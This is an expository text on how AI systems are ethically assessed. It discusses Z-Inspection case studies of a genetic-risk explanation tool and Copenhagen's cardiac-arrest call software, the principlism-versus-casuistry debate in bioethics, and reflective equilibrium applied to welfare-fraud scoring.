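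The team then splits into working groups by background. Each group studies the scenarios separately, so that one confident speaker can't sway everyone, and describes the issues it finds in its own words. Some of these issues are tensions, where serving one value means sacrificing some of another. The assessors sort tensions into three kinds, which call for different recommendations:

| Kind of tension | Meaning | Usual recommendation |
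| --- | --- | --- |
| True dilemma | Any AI system for this task would face it | Say openly which trade-off the owners chose and why |
| Dilemma in practice | It comes from the features of this system | Improve the system, for example with more data or further testing |
| False dilemma | Some option serves both values | Take that option |

Next, each group maps its issues to the seven European requirements, which include transparency and accountability. People from every group then merge the maps into one list by consensus. In the resolve phase, the team makes recommendations to the owners and, where necessary, plans how to monitor the system.

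### A tool that explains genetic risk

In April 2026, *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee et al.) reported an assessment that had begun in Seoul a year earlier. The assessment concerned polygenic risk scores for type 2 diabetes, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited risk of the disease. A doctor who sees only the score can't tell what produced it, so researchers at Seoul National University built XPRS, a tool that shows how much each gene and variant contributed. They trained it on data from Korea and Japan.

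The team had 16 members. Seven worked on ethics, law and human rights, five on medicine and two on technology. The other two, including the project leader, Roberto Zicari, belonged to no group. The medical group included the two developers of XPRS. Its later meetings were for assessment only, but the paper lists both developers as members. The member list includes no patient representative, and the hospital departments it names are nephrology and infectious diseases, not diabetes care.

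Beuthan and colleagues include the template for the scenarios but not the finished scenarios, though they describe the uses they considered. A doctor might use XPRS to explain why a patient's risk is high, to recommend more frequent glucose tests or earlier drug treatment, or to plan follow-up visits. A health service might use it to screen a whole population. In one example, XPRS would show the person with the highest score in a large Korean health study at the far end of the range and highlight the genes that contributed most.

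Suppose a doctor shows those charts to that patient during a short appointment. The medical group's first concern was that nobody had defined which decision the charts should inform, so two doctors might respond differently to the same score. The charts could also be technically correct but useless to both doctor and patient. The patient might mistake the score for a diagnosis, although it is based only on genes, not weight, diet or exercise. XPRS was supposed to improve such conversations, but nobody had tested whether it did.

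The group saw a tension between completeness and clarity. A detailed explanation is hard to use in a short appointment, while a simple one may hide how uncertain the score is. The technical group added that patients might want to see the tool's output for themselves, but that this could do them more harm than good. All three groups raised the question of explanations, and they mapped it differently:

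| Group | Issue | Requirements it chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | Doctors may not be able to interpret the genetic charts | Transparency; technical robustness and safety |
| Technical | Doctors and patients need different explanations | Transparency; human agency and oversight; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Ethics, law and human rights | Are the explanations good, and do people understand them? | Accountability; technical robustness and safety |

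Each choice is defensible, but a reader who sorted the issues by requirement would find versions of the same problem under five of the seven headings. Beuthan and colleagues publish each group's map but no merged version, so it isn't clear how they would have reconciled the maps.

Another tension was between accuracy and privacy. Using more of a patient's genome might make the predictions slightly better, but it would expose more sensitive information. The medical group mapped this issue to privacy and data governance, and suggested running the tool with different amounts of genetic data to see how much the extra data helped. If it helps very little, the developers can protect privacy while losing little accuracy. A team that only had to confirm it had considered collecting less data would have had no reason to run this experiment.

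The ethics group asked whether people could choose not to learn their risk. A score can stay with someone for life, and a screening programme might give people no real chance to decline. The group mapped this "right not to know" to privacy and transparency.

The team recommended that the developers define who should use XPRS, for what purpose, and when it shouldn't be used. It also wanted separate explanations for doctors and patients that clearly showed the uncertainty, a warning whenever a patient's data fell outside the range of the training data, and tests on independent data. The technical group proposed suspending the tool if its accuracy fell below a medically acceptable level, but the team didn't define that level.

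The team concluded that XPRS was "not yet ready for clinical use", which was unsurprising for a research prototype, and the developers had little to lose by agreeing. The researchers' plan for a follow-up user study is more useful, because testing whether the explanations help people understand their risk and make better decisions would provide evidence for the tool's main claim.

### Comparison with HUDERIA

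The ethics group also tried part of HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, and one of its officials belonged to the group. HUDERIA has four steps: analysing the risks of the system's context, engaging the people with a stake in the system, assessing its impacts, and planning how to reduce them. Assessors consider how serious a harm would be, how many people it would affect, how likely it is and whether it is reversible.

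Beuthan and colleagues found that HUDERIA's first step covers much of the same ground as socio-technical scenarios. They considered its second step more rigorous than Z-Inspection in identifying everyone with a stake. HUDERIA also gives assessors a structure based on human-rights law, whereas Z-Inspection leaves more to discussion.

The group had ChatGPT draft the answers for the first step. The draft included some points the experts hadn't discussed, but also errors and generalities. Reviewing it was awkward because nobody in the group had written the answers or could explain them. The group eventually focused on four areas: dignity and physical and mental integrity, privacy, equality, and children. For example, a family might believe that a child's score determines the child's future, even though scores may be less predictive at a young age. The draft also listed the risk that insurers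 or employers could misuse the scores.

Beuthan and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. This is plausible, but the trial can't show which method would have found more on its own, because the experts had held their own discussions before reviewing the draft and nobody completed HUDERIA without a chatbot.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

The earlier *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) examines a system already in use at Copenhagen's emergency call centre. According to the paper, the centre failed to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Each minute without resuscitation cuts the chance of survival by about 10%. In autumn 2020 the centre began using software that monitors calls and alerts the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests.

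In an early test on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, the software caught more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers had, and typically recognised them in 44 seconds instead of 54. But in a randomised trial with 5,242 calls, showing dispatchers the alerts did not significantly improve their recognition of cardiac arrests. The centre had started using the software before the trial's results came out.

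About 30 people took part in the assessment, including the researcher who had led the project at the emergency service. They obtained anonymised data from the trial and confirmed its result. To work out why the alerts hadn't helped, they then considered what happens during a call. Fewer than one alert in five was correct, and dispatchers couldn't see what had triggered it, so they may have stopped trusting the software. The team offered distrust and alert fatigue as possible explanations but didn't test them. It was also unclear whether dispatchers were supposed to obey the software. If it detects cardiac arrests that people miss, more patients could die if dispatchers are allowed to ignore it. Requiring them to obey would send ambulances to more false alarms and leave nobody able to correct the software.

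In one workshop, the team learned that the software missed more cardiac arrests when callers weren't with the patient, for instance because they were in another room or driving to the scene. A general checklist probably wouldn't have revealed this. Its fairness questions might well have led the team to another finding, that the software did worse with callers who spoke no Danish or had a strong dialect, but fairness checklists don't cover callers who aren't with the patient. Those callers matter only because of how emergency calls work. Someone could now add a question about them to a checklist for emergency services.

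A checklist would have been enough for a different finding. The software had no certificate as a medical device, and the team couldn't tell whether the authorities had properly assessed its safety. The team recommended that the owners ask the Danish authorities whether the software needed one.

The team was less convincing in how it classified tensions. It called eight of the nine true dilemmas, including one between fairness and accuracy. But it attributed that tension to biased training data and recommended more representative data, which would make it a dilemma in practice. The label matters because the usual response to a true dilemma is only to disclose the trade-off. The owners got better advice in this assessment, but a less careful team could use the label to excuse a fixable fault.

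### Why keep a fixed list?

The designers of Z-Inspection criticize checklists, but they still sort their findings under a fixed list of requirements. Zicari and colleagues explain that they found issues easily in Copenhagen, but that so many experts with different interests could have kept talking indefinitely. Mapping each issue to the list forced them to reach a set of results. It also gave cardiologists, lawyers and programmers a common vocabulary. The owners can use the results when they prepare for the EU AI Act, which refers to the same guidelines.

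Z-Inspection is still a substantive assessment because the assessors, not the list, decide the verdict. They have to judge whether an issue filed under "transparency" is trivial or serious enough to stop a release. They can also record a problem that doesn't fit the list. The wider social effects of genetic testing went beyond the European guidelines, so the Korean team left them unmapped but still included them in its report. Teams elsewhere could replace the European list with another, such as UNESCO's principles, without changing the rest of the process.

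Zicari and colleagues admit that sorting issues by requirement sacrifices some ethical nuance. It can also fail when there are many issues. When more than 40 experts assessed a system that estimated lung damage from COVID-19, they found over 50 issues. Vetter and colleagues report that sorting these by requirement didn't work because the working groups had assigned similar issues to very different requirements. They wrote software to find issues with similar descriptions, and people then merged them by consensus.

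### How much depends on the people involved

Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the assessors' backgrounds. Their past teams lacked specialists in human behaviour and in how people interact with machines. In Copenhagen this was a serious gap, because the main puzzle was why trained dispatchers didn't benefit from the alerts. A team can recruit someone once it notices such a gap, but Vetter and colleagues found that late additions could unbalance the discussion.

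The assessors work unpaid, and the network takes no money from the system's owners. This removes one source of pressure, but volunteers have limited time and some contribute much more than others. The teams never had enough qualified people to review a system's code, check its security or try to make it misbehave. Ivanov and Penchev (2024), in *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, want to add benchmarks to the method so it handles technical questions better. Benchmarks would help only where assessors can run the system. In Copenhagen the vendor kept the details of its software secret, and the assessors couldn't test it themselves.

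The method also needs willing owners, who request the assessment, supply most of the information and can ignore the recommendations. Zicari and colleagues expect owners who volunteer to be open to change, which is probably true, but owners with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer. Nobody can fail a system under Z-Inspection the way a journal's editor can reject a paper, which limits Vetter and colleagues' comparison of the process to scientific peer review.

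Nobody seems to have compared Z-Inspection with a checklist in a controlled study. Vetter and colleagues compare it with other frameworks only conceptually. Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare*, recommend it on the network's behalf as a protection against box-ticking. They acknowledge there is little evidence on how such assessments affect a system's long-term performance or public trust.

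The published assessments can't separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of assembling so many experts. Fifteen specialists who spent the same number of hours on ALTAI might find just as much. Researchers could test this by giving similar teams the same system and the same amount of time, having half the teams use scenarios and the rest use ALTAI, and counting how many of the system's known faults each team found.

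## Should ethical judgement start from principles or from cases?

The three groups that assessed the Korean genetic-risk tool all worried about its explanations, but they classified the problem under different ethical requirements. Medical ethicists have argued since the 1980s about what follows when people agree on a problem but not on the principle it violates. Principlists reason from a few general principles, while casuists reason from concrete cases in which the right verdict is already clear.

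### How principlism works

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the best-known version of the principle-based approach in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979; eighth edition 2019). They group moral obligations under four principles: respecting people's capacity to make their own decisions (autonomy), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), doing good while weighing benefits against risks and costs (beneficence), and sharing benefits, risks and costs fairly (justice). None of the four ranks above the others, and *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (Beauchamp, 1994) describes them as firm obligations that give way only when a conflicting obligation outweighs them.

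Beauchamp and Childress took the principles from medical tradition and "the common morality" rather than from a philosophical theory. The common morality is the set of norms that they believe all reasonable people share. Some critics deny that it exists, and Childress and Beauchamp (2021) reply in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* that these critics have misunderstood the claim.

Principles this general need more detail before anyone can act on them. Beauchamp adopts a method called specification, which the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed in 1990. For example, under the principle of beneficence, a doctor who also does research owes care to present patients and owes future patients the knowledge that research could bring. A hospital could specify the principle by forbidding doctors to use their own patients in research. If that would prevent valuable studies, the hospital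 could instead allow both roles if doctors tell patients about the conflict of interest. Beauchamp stresses that people have to invent such rules because they can't deduce them from the principle.

Some conflicts remain after specification, and then someone has to balance one principle against another. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, list six conditions that Beauchamp and Childress attach to this. They also give the example of a bank that identifies customers by voice and could do so more accurately by adding images of their faces, at some cost to privacy. The bank would have to answer questions like these:

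| Condition for overriding a principle | Question for the bank |
| --- | --- |
| The reasons for the favoured principle are stronger | Does preventing fraud matter more here than collecting less personal data? |
| The override has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose | Will face images actually reduce fraud? |
| No morally better alternative exists | Would a code sent to the customer's phone work as well? |
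| The infringement is as small as possible | Could the bank ask for an image only when a payment is large? |
| The bad effects are as small as possible | How will the bank keep the images secure? |
| Everyone affected gets impartial treatment | Will the system reject some groups of customers more often than others? |

The bank can collect evidence on most of these questions. But the condition about stronger reasons doesn't specify what makes a reason strong. Sanderson and colleagues point out that one team might favour whatever brings the greatest total benefit and another whatever most helps the worst-off. Both teams could follow the conditions and make opposite choices.

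### How casuistry works

Casuistry has had a bad reputation since 1656, when Blaise Pascal began publishing attacks on Jesuit priests for excusing the sins of the rich and well-born. Albert Jonsen, a bioethicist, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher whose model of argument was borrowed by safety engineers, tried to rehabilitate it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

*Principles and Particularity* (Arras, 1994) illustrates casuistry with a nursing-home director who wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. These patients can't give informed consent. A casuist begins with a paradigm, a case whose verdict nobody disputes, such as the experiments in which Nazi doctors froze prisoners to death. Those victims didn't consent either, so the paradigm counts against the study.

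The casuist then looks at the differences. The Nazi doctors used captives whom they meant to kill, while the director would observe and film patients at meals. The nursing home is regulated, relatives would have to consent, and an ethics committee would oversee the work. Research on young children might fall between the two. The casuist may approve the study, though less confidently than they condemn the Nazi experiments, because the study is less like any clear example.

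Casuists use rules, such as "no research without consent", but treat them as summaries of earlier verdicts. A rule creates a presumption, which the details of a new situation can overturn. How much weight casuists give consent against the benefits of research depends on who the subjects are and what the researchers want to do to them.

### The commission that agreed on everything but the reasons

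Toulmin came to this view while working for a US national commission on research with human subjects in the mid-1970s. Congress had created the commission after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Its 11 members had to recommend, among other things, when researchers could use children or prisoners as subjects. Five were scientists, and the rest included lawyers and theologians.

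Many onlookers expected the commissioners to quarrel endlessly. Toulmin reported in *The Tyranny of Principles* (1981), and again in a 1982 lecture, *Equity and Principles*, that they nearly always came close to agreement, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult type of situation at a time and compared it with clearer ones. But when they explained their reasons, Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones, and "they could not agree why they agreed about it".

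Toulmin concluded that the principles had added nothing to the commission's recommendations. For example, the commissioners were more certain about what consent procedures to require for research on five-year-olds than about any theory that might justify those procedures. Citing principles also did some harm, because it made the commission look more divided than it was.

The story is good evidence that people can settle a practical question without settling the theory behind it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the results "incompletely theorized agreements" and finds them throughout the law. When the US Sentencing Commission wrote its first guidelines in the 1980s, for instance, its members couldn't agree on a theory of punishment, so they started largely from the average sentences judges had been giving.

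The agreement is much weaker evidence that the verdicts were right. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, warns that committees under pressure to agree may avoid awkward issues or defer to a forceful member. A committee may also lack anyone who would have objected. The commission that decided when researchers could experiment on prisoners had no prisoner among its members. Benjamin thinks a consensus carries moral weight if the group is broad and well informed, considers every reasonable position, and lets nobody dominate. Toulmin's account, which is one participant's recollection, addresses some of these conditions but can't establish that all of them were met.

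Toulmin's account also leaves out a good deal of agreement on principles. The same commission produced the *Belmont Report* (1978), which names three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* describes these as the general principles on which the commission's recommendations rested. The commissioners disagreed about religion and the foundations of ethics, but apparently not about principles at the level that Beauchamp and Childress use. John Stuart Mill similarly observed, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, that people agree more easily on intermediate principles than on first principles. Jonsen was one of the commissioners, and Beauchamp, who worked for the commission, wrote most of the *Belmont Report*, so leading figures on both sides of the dispute could cite the commission in their support.

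Other committees have had the opposite experience. Benjamin describes a hospital committee that spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse lifesaving blood transfusions. It could list the competing principles but couldn't agree on guidelines, so it left the decision to patients and their doctors. In 1991 the ethics committee of the American organ-sharing network agreed on three principles for allocating organs, and agreed to give medical benefit and fairness equal status. But it couldn't agree on whether alcoholics who had stopped drinking should compete equally for livers, and the subcommittee that drafted the document split three to two in an informal vote.

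So neither kind of agreement is reliably easier to reach. The commission may have done well because research abuses had given it unusually clear paradigms, whereas the liver question had no similar starting point.

### The argument against principles

Casuists' objections to principlism can be set out in four steps. Most of the examples come from Arras, who is sympathetic to casuistry but not to its extreme forms.

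1. Principles conflict, and they don't specify which should prevail. A doctor who lies to cheer up a patient violates autonomy but can plead beneficence.
2. Even a single principle often fails to produce a verdict. Acting in the "best interests" of a severely impaired newborn could mean prolonging life, preventing pain or protecting dignity.
3. People can accept the same words and mean different things. When Arras was writing, both American and German law recognised a woman's autonomy. American law gave her more freedom to have an abortion, while German law restricted that freedom but offered her more support.
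4. Anyone who gets from principles to a verdict has therefore made judgements that the principles didn't supply.

Casuists conclude that it would be more honest to start with judgements about particular cases. Arras recalls a doctor who had taken a week-long course in principlism and called it "really objective", like a science. Some of principlism's less careful users treated it as a box-ticking exercise, reciting what each principle seemed to require and then announcing a conclusion.

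Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, philosophers who were not casuists, made a related complaint in 1990 that the four principles were little more than checklists of things to remember. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, argues that no critics have shaped principlism more than these two and their colleague Charles Culver. They proposed a single, more complete theory of morality. Beauchamp replies that specific rules were always part of the method, and that no theory could anticipate every conflict.

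Specification is the principlists' main answer to the casuists. Once a hospital has a rule that doctors may study their own patients only after disclosing the conflict of interest, staff know what to do and outsiders can check whether they did it. Arras objects that the hospital still had to weigh research against patients' interests to write the rule, and the principle of beneficence doesn't determine how to do that. The objection is correct, but specification still has an advantage over weighing each situation afresh, because the written rule also binds the hospital in later cases, where the result may be less convenient.

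The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives a more general reply in *Practical Principles and Practical Judgment* (2001). No rule can contain complete instructions for its own use, because those instructions would need further instructions. Principles therefore always leave room for judgement, and it is unfair to hold this against principlism in particular. For O'Neill, a person who faces several principles has to look for an action that respects as many of them as possible, much as an architect looks for a design that meets a budget and a building code. The bank in the earlier example might find that sending a code to the customer's phone protects both money and privacy, which would leave it no conflict to resolve.

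This answers the complaint that principles need judgement. It doesn't help much when every available action violates something important, as with a pregnant patient who refuses a transfusion. It also doesn't fully answer the worry that people use the same words to mean different things. Only specifying the principles can expose that disagreement, and people who want to keep their consensus have a reason not to do so.

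### The argument against concrete cases

The casuist's method depends on someone choosing the right examples and describing them in the right way. Arras shows how much the description matters by telling the same story twice. In the short version, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his hospital room and could infect others. The question is whether staff may lock him in.

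In the longer version, the room is very cold and the hospital is short of blankets. Staff have promised him a television and a telephone but haven't brought them, and he goes looking for them. Nurses take away his clothes, and at one point guards handcuff his hands and feet to the bed. The doctor in charge has never spoken to him. She is pregnant and afraid of infection because the hospital has no proper masks. He refuses one drug when it is injected into a muscle, which hurts, but accepts it through a vein. After he gets a warmer room, a television and a phone, he is less difficult for a while.

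The staff's short summary of the tuberculosis patient's case resembles other cases in which a dangerous patient has to be confined, but the longer version looks more like neglect by a hospital. A casuist who had only the summary would probably choose the wrong paradigm. The Z-Inspection teams had a similar problem when a system's owners controlled the description of how people would use it. O'Neill, in *Power of Example*, observes that two influential kinds of ethical writing treat examples as relatively independent of theory. The tuberculosis case suggests that this independence is hard to maintain, because whoever writes the example has already decided which facts matter.

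Even with a complete description of a case, the casuist has to decide which similarities to other cases matter. The Alzheimer's study resembles the Nazi experiments in lacking the subjects' consent, but it is nearly harmless. It also takes place in a different country, which nobody thinks matters. To explain why harm is relevant and geography isn't, the casuist needs some general consideration, which Beauchamp argues is really a principle. Beauchamp makes the same point with the example of a person who will die without another's bone marrow. One can't conclude from facts alone that the second person ought to donate, however many facts there are, without a premise about what people owe each other.

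Hanson, in *Are Principles Ever Properly Ignored?*, objects that this argument assumes a sharp split between facts and values. People often see situations in moral terms from the start. Someone who watches guards chain a shivering patient to a bed may recognise cruelty without first noting neutral facts and then applying a rule about cruelty. That seems right, and it explains how the commissioners could recognise similarities between cases before they could explain them. But once two people disagree about which paradigm fits, each has to say which features matter and why, and then they are arguing about principles, at least modest ones.

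The last objection is that a group's paradigms will reflect any prejudice the group shares. For example, sentencing guidelines that start from the average of past sentences preserve whatever bias judges had. Beauchamp argues that casuists have no clear means of preventing this, and notes that casuistry declined after 1650, when it became obvious that its practitioners could justify opposite conclusions. Smith, another respondent to Beauchamp, notes that principlism is open to the same objection, because its principles also come from accepted morality, which has often been wrong.

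Toulmin replies that abuse of discretion is a reason to supervise it better, not to abolish it. Casuists can also point out that we are sometimes more certain about particular cases than about general principles. Arras says that if a moral theory approved of the Nazi experiments, most people would reject the theory. But this argument works only for extreme examples. Many doctors once considered it obviously right to hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient, and casuists who took that as their paradigm would have confidently reached the wrong conclusions. A principle of autonomy gave critics a way to challenge the practice, though they prevailed only after a long struggle.

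Most participants in this debate ended up closer together than their slogans suggest. Jonsen came to describe the casuist's task as working out which of several maxims should govern a situation, and Beauchamp says that principlists do the same. Beauchamp's *Principlism and Its Alleged Competitors* (1995) holds that casuistry and principlism aren't rivals. The remaining difference is over which should give way when a firm verdict about a case conflicts with a firm principle, and principlists now accept that either can.

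### Doing without principles

Jonathan Dancy takes a more extreme position, called particularism. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles at all, because a fact that is a reason for an action in one situation may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if you find out that they stole it from a library.

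An obvious answer is to improve the principle, for instance to "return things to their rightful owner", but particularists expect each revision to meet another exception. *Principlism, uncodifiability, and the problem of specification* (2024) defends the related claim that no code can capture everything ethics requires, and uses it to challenge the hope that principles can be fully specified. One can accept that claim without becoming a particularist, because an incomplete code may still be right most of the time, and a person who follows it will at least know when to stop and think.

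Arras criticises "hard core" casuists, who also see little use in principles. They treat a principle as a record of past decisions that can't guide new ones. Arras replies that past decisions were judgements about what matters, so a summary of them can guide new ones. A nurse who knows that hospitals should keep patients' secrets has a reason to keep a patient's secret before learning anything else about the patient.

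The philosopher Brad Hooker argues that it is hard to trust people if you can't predict what they will count as a reason. A particularist might judge each situation wisely, but a company trying to build a fair hiring program couldn't find out in advance what the particularist would accept.

### Why medicine may be a poor model for AI

AI ethics took much of its approach from principlism. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counts at least 84 sets of principles and similar statements from companies, governments and other groups. The paper cites a review that found many had converged on something like the four medical principles. For example, the expert group behind the European guidelines derived its seven requirements from respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt argues that principles helped in medicine because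 of four features that AI development lacks.

Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and the law often requires doctors to put the patient first. AI developers mostly work for companies whose main legal duties are to shareholders. A job applicant and the company selling the software that rejects them may want different things.

Medicine also has a long professional history. Its codes improved after terrible failures. For example, the Nazi experiments led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their decisions harm.

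Medicine has developed ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees, review boards and detailed guidance. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have tried them mainly in universities, away from commercial pressure.

Finally, doctors who behave badly can lose their licence, but a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually go on working. Mittelstadt cites research that found codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. People often followed a code as if it were a checklist.

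These weaknesses make vague words more dangerous. A company can easily endorse "fairness" and then define it however it likes. In the dispute over COMPAS, for example, each side had its own definition. Mittelstadt warns against mistaking a shared vocabulary for real agreement.

*Technology as uncharted territory* (Mussgnug, 2025) partly answers this question. It argues that people use AI in fields that already have norms, although AI ethicists tend to treat it as new moral ground. Therapists, for example, have long had rules about confidentiality and careful diagnosis, so a company that offers a mental-health chatbot doesn't need to wait for AI developers to work out a professional ethic. Mussgnug describes several such services that have shared users' data widely, including for advertising. Comparing this with a therapist selling session notes shows what is wrong with it.

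This gives casuists useful paradigms and weakens the point about history. It helps less with enforcement, since a therapists' association can't discipline a software company. It also works poorly for general-purpose chatbots, which people use for therapy, homework and tax advice. Mittelstadt's point about accountability is somewhat dated, because the European Union has since passed the AI Act, which carries fines. But the Act doesn't require developers to put their users' interests first, as doctors must do for their patients.

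Mittelstadt's argument against principles also applies to cases. A company whose interests differ from its users' could choose flattering paradigm cases as easily as flattering definitions, and reasoning from cases needs enforcement just as much. AI has also had less time than medicine to build up cases with clear verdicts. But Mittelstadt notes that doctors rarely cite high-level principles in their daily work and rely more on institutional policies and precedents. Some of the credit that principles get in medicine therefore belongs to concrete cases and the institutions that decide them. Mittelstadt recommends studying real AI systems to specify principles and set precedents.

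The most recent criticism concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 papers by philosophers on the ethics of such agents. It repeats the complaint that principles conflict, and adds that lists of principles neglect other traditions, such as utilitarianism and duty ethics. The second complaint is only partly fair, because Beauchamp and Childress chose principles that people from different traditions could accept. But the review found some concerns that don't clearly fit the principles most common in AI guidelines, such as the concern that people who rely on AI may get worse at noticing ethical questions.

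Cheong and colleagues also give an example that poses a problem for both principlists and casuists. An agent that adds a feature to a program may decide how long to keep users' data, whether to write personal details into a log, and whether blind people can use the new screen. These choices look like technical details, and a developer may approve them all with one click, so nobody has made them deliberately. Neither principles nor paradigm cases help with a question that nobody has noticed. Cheong and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which choices an agent must refer to a person, and recording who approved what.

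### What each view asks of an assessor

Suppose an assessor has to judge whether the Polish job centres treated a single mother fairly when the scoring system put her in the group that got the least help. The job centre says that it has too little money and that the system correctly predicted she would struggle to find work. The assessor's ethical method affects what goes into the report and what she can do about the verdict:

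| | What the assessor writes down | What counts as an error | How she can appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principlist | A specific rule, such as "no one gets less help because they care for children", and the reasons for any exception | Breaking the rule without justification, or skipping a condition, such as looking for a better alternative | Show that the rule covers her, that the exception fails a condition, or that the rule is a poor reading of justice |
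| Casuist | The clear examples the assessor used, and how her situation is like and unlike each | Missing an important difference, or choosing an example because it suits the conclusion | Offer a closer example, such as a job centre that gives up on disabled people because few employers hire them |
| Particularist | A full description of her situation and what mattered in it | Failing to notice something that mattered | Ask someone to look again; verdicts on other mothers don't bind the assessor |

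She would probably find it easiest to argue by example, which takes no knowledge of ethical theory. The rule would be more useful to managers at other job centres, because they would know in advance what they may not do. A particularist's report would give her the fullest account of her own situation but leave the next assessor free to decide the opposite. It would also be the hardest to audit, because "I looked carefully and this is what mattered" is difficult to prove wrong.

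Toulmin's own history of rules suggests that assessors of AI need more rules than Toulmin would have liked. In Toulmin's account, priests in early Rome settled disputes without giving reasons, because the town was small and people trusted them. As Rome grew, it needed junior judges who hadn't earned the same trust, and written rules kept their decisions consistent. Toulmin thinks that rules suit dealings between strangers and that discretion suits people who know each other. The assessor of an AI system and the company that built it are nearly always strangers to the people it affects.

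But appeals that consider only whether someone followed the rule can fail the people who need them most. Toulmin tells of a disabled young woman whose benefits didn't cover her rent and food, so she ran a telephone answering service from her bed. The benefits office cut her payments and demanded some of the earlier money back. She later took her own life. A television reporter said that there should be a rule to prevent such things, but Toulmin thought the office should have had the discretion to bend the rules it had. The office had apparently applied its rules correctly, so she would have lost an appeal limited to that question. She needed someone with the authority to decide that the rule was wrong for her.

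## How can one assessment use both principles and cases?

If principles and judgements about concrete cases can correct each other, an assessor needs a way to decide which to revise when they conflict. Philosophers usually answer with reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements against each other until they fit together. Some researchers have built this procedure into an assurance argument, and others have begun to collect decided cases much as courts collect precedents.

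### Reflective equilibrium

The idea comes from logic. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies our rules of inference. He answered that we give up a rule if it permits an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. John Rawls named this method reflective equilibrium and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) lists Beauchamp and Childress among the method's supporters.

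Rawls starts from "considered judgements", which people make when they know the facts, are calm enough to think and have nothing to gain from the answer. If an official's budget depends on money recovered from fraudsters, their judgement of a fraud investigation wouldn't count. Rawls then looks for principles that would explain the considered judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, he revises whichever seems weaker.

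In a narrow equilibrium, people only make their existing judgements more consistent. Rawls wanted a wide one, in which they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics. Any judgement may then change. Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, added that these background theories need independent support, since a theory that someone believes only because it fits their verdict adds nothing to the case for that verdict.

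### Scoring welfare recipients for fraud investigation

Suppose a benefits agency pays 10,000 people, of whom 200 claim dishonestly, and has enough staff to investigate 1,000 a year. If it picks people at random, it will catch about 20 dishonest claimants. It is considering software that scores recipients on details such as how often their income and household have changed. If it investigated the 1,000 highest scorers, it would catch 100.

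The four principles of medical ethics don't settle whether the agency may use the score. Beneficence is a reason to use it, because the agency would recover more money for people in need. Avoiding harm is a weaker reason to use it, since 900 honest people would face an investigation instead of 980. Respect for autonomy is a reason to tell recipients how the score works, but this would also help dishonest recipients avoid detection.

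Justice could count for or against the score. Suppose single parents make up a fifth of all recipients but half of the 900, because their incomes and households change more often. Honest single parents would then be about four times as likely as other honest recipients to be investigated. The score is unfair if justice requires that all honest people run the same risk, but fair if it requires only that people with the same record get the same treatment.

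The assessor can turn to two concrete cases with clear verdicts. One is the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud over more than a decade. The government resigned over it in January 2021. The other is random selection for checks, which tax authorities in several countries use and few people object to.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Random checks |
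| --- | --- | --- |
| How the authority chose people | Partly by a risk score that counted foreign nationality against them | By chance |
| What it assumed about them | That they were probably cheating | Nothing |
| What happened next | It stopped payments and often demanded years of benefits back, sometimes over a missing signature | It asks for documents, and payments continue |
| What people could find out | Often not even what they had supposedly done wrong | Why they were chosen and what the authority wants to see |

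The two cases differ in so many ways that the assessor can't yet tell which differences matter. The assessor can find out by imagining the cases with one difference changed at a time. If the Dutch authority had chosen parents at random and then ruined them over a missing signature, it would still have been wrong, so the consequences matter however an agency selects people. If it had chosen foreigners but only asked them for a payslip, most people would still object, because honest foreigners would have to prove themselves repeatedly while others were left alone. The grounds for selection therefore matter too, even when the consequences are mild.

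The assessor can then revise the principle. The first version might have been "treat recipients equally unless a relevant difference justifies different treatment". Dutch officials could have accepted this principle and claimed that nationality was a relevant difference. A better version is that an agency may select people for checks by chance, or because something in their own claim suggests an error. The agency must treat an error as unintentional unless it has evidence of intent, and its checks must place very little burden on honest people.

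A judgement may have to change as well. Someone impressed by random checks might judge all targeting unfair. But few people would object if the agency compared the wages people declare with their employers' records and checked those whose figures didn't match, so the judgement is too broad and has to change.

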